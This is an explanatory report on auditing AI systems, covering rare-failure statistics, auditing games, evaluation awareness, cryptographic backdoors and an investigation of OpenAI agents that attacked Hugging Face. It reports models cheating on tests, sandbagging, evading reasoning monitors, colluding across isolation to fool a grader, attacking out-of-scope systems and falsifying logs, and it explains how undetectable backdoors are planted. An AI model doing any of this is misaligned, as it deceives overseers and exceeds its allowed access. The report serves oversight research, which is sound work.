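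The formula requires independent tests. Bloom can produce 50 conversations by writing ten scenarios and making four variations of each. If all 50 are clean, the formula gives a bound of 6%. But variations on one scenario tend to give similar results. If the variations were exact copies, the tester would in effect have run only ten tests, and the exact bound for ten clean tests is 26%.

The judge must also notice every failure. A judge that catches only half of them doubles the bound to 6/n.

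### Tests drawn from real use

The hardest requirement is that the tests be a random sample of real use. Most safety tests aren't, because testers choose prompts likely to cause trouble. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to meet this requirement at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real traffic to check their predictions.

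The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison includes only categories where both applied. Predicting how often each kind would occur was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

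The method's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their test set-up and the live product. Such differences can therefore cause much larger errors than the sampling error that the 3/n bound measures.

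Even real conversations sample only past use by some users. The study left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their chats. Use also changes with the seasons, the news and new tools, and a more capable model may attract tasks that nobody gave the old one. The typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within a single release than between releases, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this.

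Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI still considers traditional targeted tests better for finding such failures.

Outside auditors seldom have access to private chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. By the 3/n rule, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones. For six kinds of agent misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Auditors can therefore learn something useful about ordinary chat from old public data, but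 much less about agents, which can do the most damage on their own.

Adversarial users break the assumption because they do not send random prompts. An attacker can vary a request until something works, then repeat it or share it with others. If a prompt draws out forbidden instructions 1% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting them at least once. If such prompts are very rare in ordinary use, a random sample of conversations will probably contain none of them, so a clean result on that sample does not show what an attacker can achieve.

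### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A test that records only success or failure discards information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used that information to forecast failures at a larger scale. It measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the bad behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single test would probably give a clean result, but the elicitation probability is 0.1%.

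The method ranks the test queries by elicitation probability and uses only the ten highest. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fits a straight line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. To forecast the worst of n queries, the tester sets S to 1/n and reads the score off the line. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which predicts this pattern for the upper end of many distributions, though not all.

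To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, or 10⁻³, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%, or 10⁻². The size of the exponent has shrunk from 3 to 2, which is two-thirds of its previous value. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 1.33 and then 0.89. The worst query in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 13%, even though no query in the test came close to that.

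Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They extrapolated from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000. Across these settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

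They also calculated the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, with one reply sampled for each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Over many queries, the chance that at least one extracts dangerous information can be high even when the chance for each query is small. A deployment can therefore leak the information even if no single query reliably extracts it.

These are good results for a hard problem, but the conditions were favourable. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, the simulated attackers did not adapt, and the deployment was at most a thousand times larger than the test. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because checking every possible wording would have taken far more computation.

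Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested forecasting under harder conditions. They used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Those models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the error may differ in size for frontier models, but it could have the same causes. If deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, the fitted line describes only the inputs in the test. The points may also follow a curve instead of a line. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can fix the missing-input problem when common inputs carry little information about rare ones, and they propose training models to fail more predictably instead.

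Other researchers make rare failures more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do this for a single query. The tester alters the model's activations to make it less safe, samples replies from the altered version, and gives each harmful reply less weight the less likely it was in the original. With 500 samples, this can estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method requires deeper access to the model than most outside auditors have had.

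*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare, extreme behaviour using only the model's replies. The method starts from random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst thousandth. Eshra and colleagues used it to measure excessively long and repetitive replies. The estimates changed substantially with the method of generating random prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use. Without a realistic sample of prompts, even a precise estimate can misrepresent how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

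### When scoring decides the result: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trouble deciding how to score what the model had done. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It had good access by the standards of outside testing, including the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, the raw reasoning text and OpenAI's instructions for setting up its coding software.

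The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

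| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures may understate a model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. More runs of the same tests would have narrowed the intervals but not shown which treatment was right.

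METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was not far beyond its rivals. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's own evidence, which an independent measurement should have made unnecessary.

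METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

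## Finding behaviour that a model hides

METR's concern that later models might misbehave less visibly applies to any test based on a model's behaviour. Such a test is informative about real use only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and there are several reasons why it might not.

Someone who controls part of the training can plant a trigger (also called a backdoor), so that the model misbehaves only when the input has a particular feature. For example, a coding model might write insecure code only in files that mention a certain company, and a tester who never mentions that company would miss the problem. A model can also learn a hidden objective, such as pleasing whatever grades it, that looks like helpfulness in most situations. A model may deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", on a test of dangerous abilities and so appear safer than it is. A model with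 evaluation awareness recognises when it is being tested, and may then behave better or worse than usual.

When auditors find nothing in a real model, they can't look up whether they missed something. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and have other people search for it.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, partly by training it on documents describing those flaws. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. Goyal and colleagues noted that the fourth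 could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data.

Access to the training data probably explains much of the difference. A team that can search the data may come across the documents about graders and then check whether the model acts on them. A team that sees only outputs must first consider that the model might care about its graders, then recognise small oddities in its answers as signs of that. This team could not simply ask the model, because it had learned not to admit its objective.

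But only one team worked without internal access, so the game cannot separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. It also doesn't show how much the weights would have helped without the data. The same people couldn't repeat the game, since they now knew the answer.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

AuditBench, from February 2026, gets around this by using a software agent as the investigator. An agent can start afresh on the same model as often as the researchers like.

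Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted the behaviour with either sample conversations that showed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. One kind of training against confession worked better because it explicitly penalised confessions.

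The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then named ten behaviours the model might be hiding. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
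| Chat, and having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, and any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, and altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

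The "helper" is a second language model that writes many different prompts for the technique and returns all the results. The three techniques work by taking the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to keep its secret. They raised the average success rate only when the helper applied them. None of them requires access to the model's internals, but they require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers.

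These success rates come from lenient scoring, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Good evidence that does not help the investigator

Five of the tools gave the agent some form of white-box access. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

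A tool can therefore find the right evidence inside a model without helping the investigator, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. One model in the benchmark cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found a good clue, features related to the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

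Sometimes a tool distracted the agent. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. When it had Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the model directly only about a third as often. The transcripts helped it detect a model's tendency to agree with users even when they were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The agent also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text without a helper, it never did.

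Internal access sometimes helped the agent. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. On an easy version of that model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two techniques that need no internal access.

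This result seems to conflict with the 2025 game, in which the team without internal access lost, but the successful teams there also had the training data, which AuditBench did not give its agent. Human experts may also make better use of a vague clue than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. AuditBench is good evidence that giving an investigator a white-box tool is not enough, but it doesn't show that internal access has little value to a skilled team.

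### Deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, led by the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, only some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to work out which ones. Each team had three or four people.

The red team trained the underperforming models to do worse unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task, which proved that it still had the ability. The password could not hint at how to solve the task.

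In the first phase of the main game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. The red team had trained its underperforming models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. It had also given models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make benign ones look suspicious.

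Probes for signs of deception in the models' activations worked better than reading transcripts. They correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them. Goyal and colleagues' probes were similarly unreliable on unfamiliar lies.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. This led it to the underperforming model it had missed, but it still got three of the five wrong. The most useful method was fine-tuning on the test task itself, where a single correct worked example restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Training on examples from a different task did not work, nor did training the model not to refuse.

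Models that were not hiding ability sometimes improved after the same training, so an improvement does not prove that a model was hiding it. An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still train it on a correct example and use the higher score. This requires permission to fine-tune, which many outside auditors lack, and a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for an open-ended task. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method to developers as a short-term measure.

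The blue team saw only ten models across a practice game and the main one, too few to give a reliable detection rate. A model that underperforms because of a password may also be easier to restore than one that underperforms to pursue a goal.

### Are planted flaws a fair test?

The researchers acknowledge that the planted flaws in all these games may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. Planted flaws may be easier to find because brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small part of the model in ways that interpretability tools can detect. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely through the model.

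The red team's models may also be harder to catch than a model that came to underperform by accident in training, because they were built to defeat the blue team. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models did not have to plan it in their written reasoning, where an auditor might have read it. Taylor and colleagues think a model that reasons about its strategy could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the auditor's attempts.

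AuditBench gives some idea of how much the origin of a flaw matters. Every group of models had the same 14 behaviours, but the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble, if either. Sheshadri and colleagues' answer is to test each auditing tool on models trained in many different ways, which is sensible but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

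The success rates therefore don't measure the chance that an audit will catch a natural flaw. The games are more useful for checking claims that a model has no hidden flaws. The blue team's first-phase methods failed to identify a model that was certainly underperforming, so finding nothing with the same methods isn't strong evidence that a model is free of flaws. It would be stronger if natural flaws were easier to find, but neither study gives a reason to think they are.

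Natural cases would be stronger evidence, but there are few of them. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo Research had constructed the situation, and strong instructions about the model's goal significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so this case is only partly natural. Collections of natural cases, like incident logs, also leave out whatever nobody noticed.

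### Evaluation awareness in the models of 2026

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measures whether models can recognise a test. Twelve models were each asked to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families, the newest model did best.

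The figures depend somewhat on the method. Questions that worked well on one model could be nearly useless on another, so the researchers chose the questions separately for each. The models also rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini, which can change the ranking if the real transcripts come from a mixture of models. A model might also hide its awareness when asked about it, which Li and colleagues did not test.

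More importantly, the benchmark measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted or acts on it.

Recent models mention being tested without being prompted. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than its earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, gives figures from Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

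In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given the short testing period and its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes another case, taken from an Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model for a similar reason.

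Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. It did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted out of bounds, so a model that thinks it is in a test may still do real harm.

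### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness stated in a model's reasoning has limited effect on its behaviour. OpenAI's results for Astra are consistent with this. When the company replayed about 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its reasoning showed awareness of a test more often (9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8%). The reduction was about 57% after OpenAI left out every task where it had found such signs in either model's reasoning, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement.

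*Unstated* awareness still might. Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. A probe on each model's activations could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' replies to test questions, and prompts whose activations looked most test-like were barely more likely to make a model mention a test. These models are much smaller than Astra, but Anthropic also found significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model, which did not always put it into words.

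Testers with access to a model's activations can suppress its awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be somewhat easier to misuse than it appears in ordinary tests. Anthropic offers the alternative explanation that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, suppressing the awareness removes a safeguard that would also work in real use.

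Auditors who rely on a model's written reasoning may soon have less of it to read. Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. When OpenAI told it to underperform without getting caught, it could evade the monitors designed to detect this. The model was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it is inclined to do this on its own. OpenAI concluded that auditing needs methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

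### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Better tools may narrow many of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can do against a malicious trainer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, to get whichever decision it wants. Without the key, no test can tell the model from an honestly trained one unless the test's running time grows out of all proportion to the size of the problem.

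Their first construction works on any model, against testers who can only query it. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a hidden signature and, if there is none, answers exactly as the original model would. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Much of the internet's security relies on the assumption that such forgery is infeasible, so even a million queries that reveal nothing wrong would not rule out such a trigger.

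The second construction is more surprising, because it stays hidden even from testers who have the complete model and its training data. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers. The malicious trainer replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and otherwise follows the method. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple methods, one based on random Fourier features and the other on networks with a single hidden layer. Frontier models are far more complicated, and the proof does not cover the way developers train them.

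The theorem depends on unproven assumptions, though cryptographers routinely rely on similar ones. It shows that someone can deliberately build an undetectable trigger, but gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one by accident. An accidental hidden objective has no secret key protecting it, so a good enough tool might find it, but the theorem doesn't show that such a tool exists.

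Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't require finding the trigger. A client could check the training itself, including where the random numbers came from, although this works best when the client knows exactly which training method to use. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Training the model a little further may not remove the trigger, because their signature-based version can survive it.

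*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels on some of its training examples, cannot achieve the same secrecy. For the attack to work, the model must learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

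Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

This is encouraging for a developer worried that an outsider has tampered with its data, but less so for an external auditor. The defender in Kaneko's proof already has inputs known to set off the trigger, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know whether there is a trigger. A dishonest developer also controls the weights and the random numbers, not just the labels. To rule out that kind of tampering, an auditor would need evidence about how the company trained the model, because testing the finished model isn't enough.

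## Auditing the company from inside

A company holds most of the evidence about how it trained a model, how its staff use the model and what its monitoring catches. In 2026, a few outside researchers began to examine this evidence as embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records and staff.

### What a finished model doesn't show

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Suppose a model learns early in training to raise its score by tampering with the program that grades it. The developer notices and penalises the tampering until it stops appearing in tests. An auditor who has only the finished model can't tell whether the tendency is gone or the model now tampers only when nobody would notice. Checkpoints saved earlier in training,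 along with the training records, would at least show the auditor that there was a problem and how the developer dealt with it.

Apollo Research calls this kind of examination a training-run assessment. It can include intermediate checkpoints, transcripts from training, the tasks and reward signals, the examples used for fine-tuning, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it intends to carry out training-run assessments itself. But the 2025 auditing game also supports the argument, since the teams that found the hidden objective could search the training data.

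Some models never reach the pre-release stage, when outsiders usually test them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95% of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face to a research model that OpenAI had not intended for production. Even very thorough pre-release testing would not have included it.

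The danger also depends on the company. Two developers could give the same agent the same permissions, but if one reads its monitoring alerts within minutes and the other lets them pile up, the second runs a greater risk. Every test of the model itself would give the same result for both.

In October 2026, METR proposed that developers share evidence on three matters that tests of finished models mostly miss. The first is companies' internal incidents, and whether training may suppress signs of worse misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend). The second is whether internal agents could get away with serious harm. The third is how much AI is speeding up the companies' own progress.

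### Four developers in one month

METR had already tried assessing whole companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. They also supplied non-public information about those models' abilities, the pace of progress, and how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report about all four.

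The subject was "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. *Means* covered the harmful actions the agents were able to take, *motive* covered whether they might attempt them, and *opportunity* covered whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Outsiders can learn something about means from public models, but they need the company's help to judge opportunity. METR drew partly on an exercise in which a red-teamer worked inside Anthropic.

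METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to detect and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The assessment covered companies over a set period (16 February to 16 March), so it did not depend on their release schedules. A developer that had kept its best model in-house for half a year would still have had to show it, which is a real improvement on pre-release testing. However, METR designed the pilot to be easy to join. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the participants, so a customer or regulator can't use the report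 to find out which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

### The second exercise: eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, but its list of risk assessments doesn't include a second one covering all four developers. The only later entry, dated August to October 2026, appears to be a study of Anthropic alone.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

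METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The acceleration is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

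METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. An outsider with only the released models could hardly have made this estimate, because it requires ruling out other causes. For example, METR could see how much computing power Anthropic had used, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The interviews also needed checking against the data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate of 2, because a worker's output on certain tasks can increase more than a company's rate of progress. But an auditor who relied on interviews alone might have reported a much larger speedup.

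Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in response that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His agreement is mildly reassuring, since readers can't check much of the work themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR did not simply endorse the company's view. With the same access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they describe as relatively lightweight.

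### Six days at OpenAI: the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July attack was also done from inside the company, but it began with a known failure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with three outside investigators, who started that evening. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

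They agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate significantly?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others closely resembled questions METR had recommended the day before in a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents.

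The plan was for two days on site. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a selection can easily leave out agents that knew about the attack but did not join it. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack developed. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, each with the agent's raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

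To check whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. Other auditors could use the same check, because it compares two records of the same events and doesn't rely on the company's assurance that it has handed everything over.

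#### What they established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them later joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks they could not complete in the required way, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. They joined the attack even though they had recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

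Some agents also falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that investigators found were all small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that an agent had altered the logs more successfully. Auditors who depend on records that an agent can change face a similar problem to financial auditors whose client can alter its accounts.

#### What they left out

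The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded earlier incidents in training and a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure. METR's post had recommended asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators covered none of these questions.

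The investigators therefore learned a lot about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI had managed them responsibly. An audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense would require both. The investigators also had to take OpenAI's word on some matters, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical steps had occurred between 26 June and 6 July. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems for it, and they couldn't run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

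#### Agents that investigate agents

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

The agents did this work badly in several ways. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their output was often wrong, overconfident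 or very hard to understand.

All these analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

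The number of agents and the order of events are relatively secure despite these problems, because the investigators could compare the messages with the transcripts. Their account of what the agents were trying to achieve is less secure, because it relies on short passages that an unreliable model often selected and summarised. Still, the investigators thought an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI help, which is easy to believe given the length of the transcripts.

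### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes

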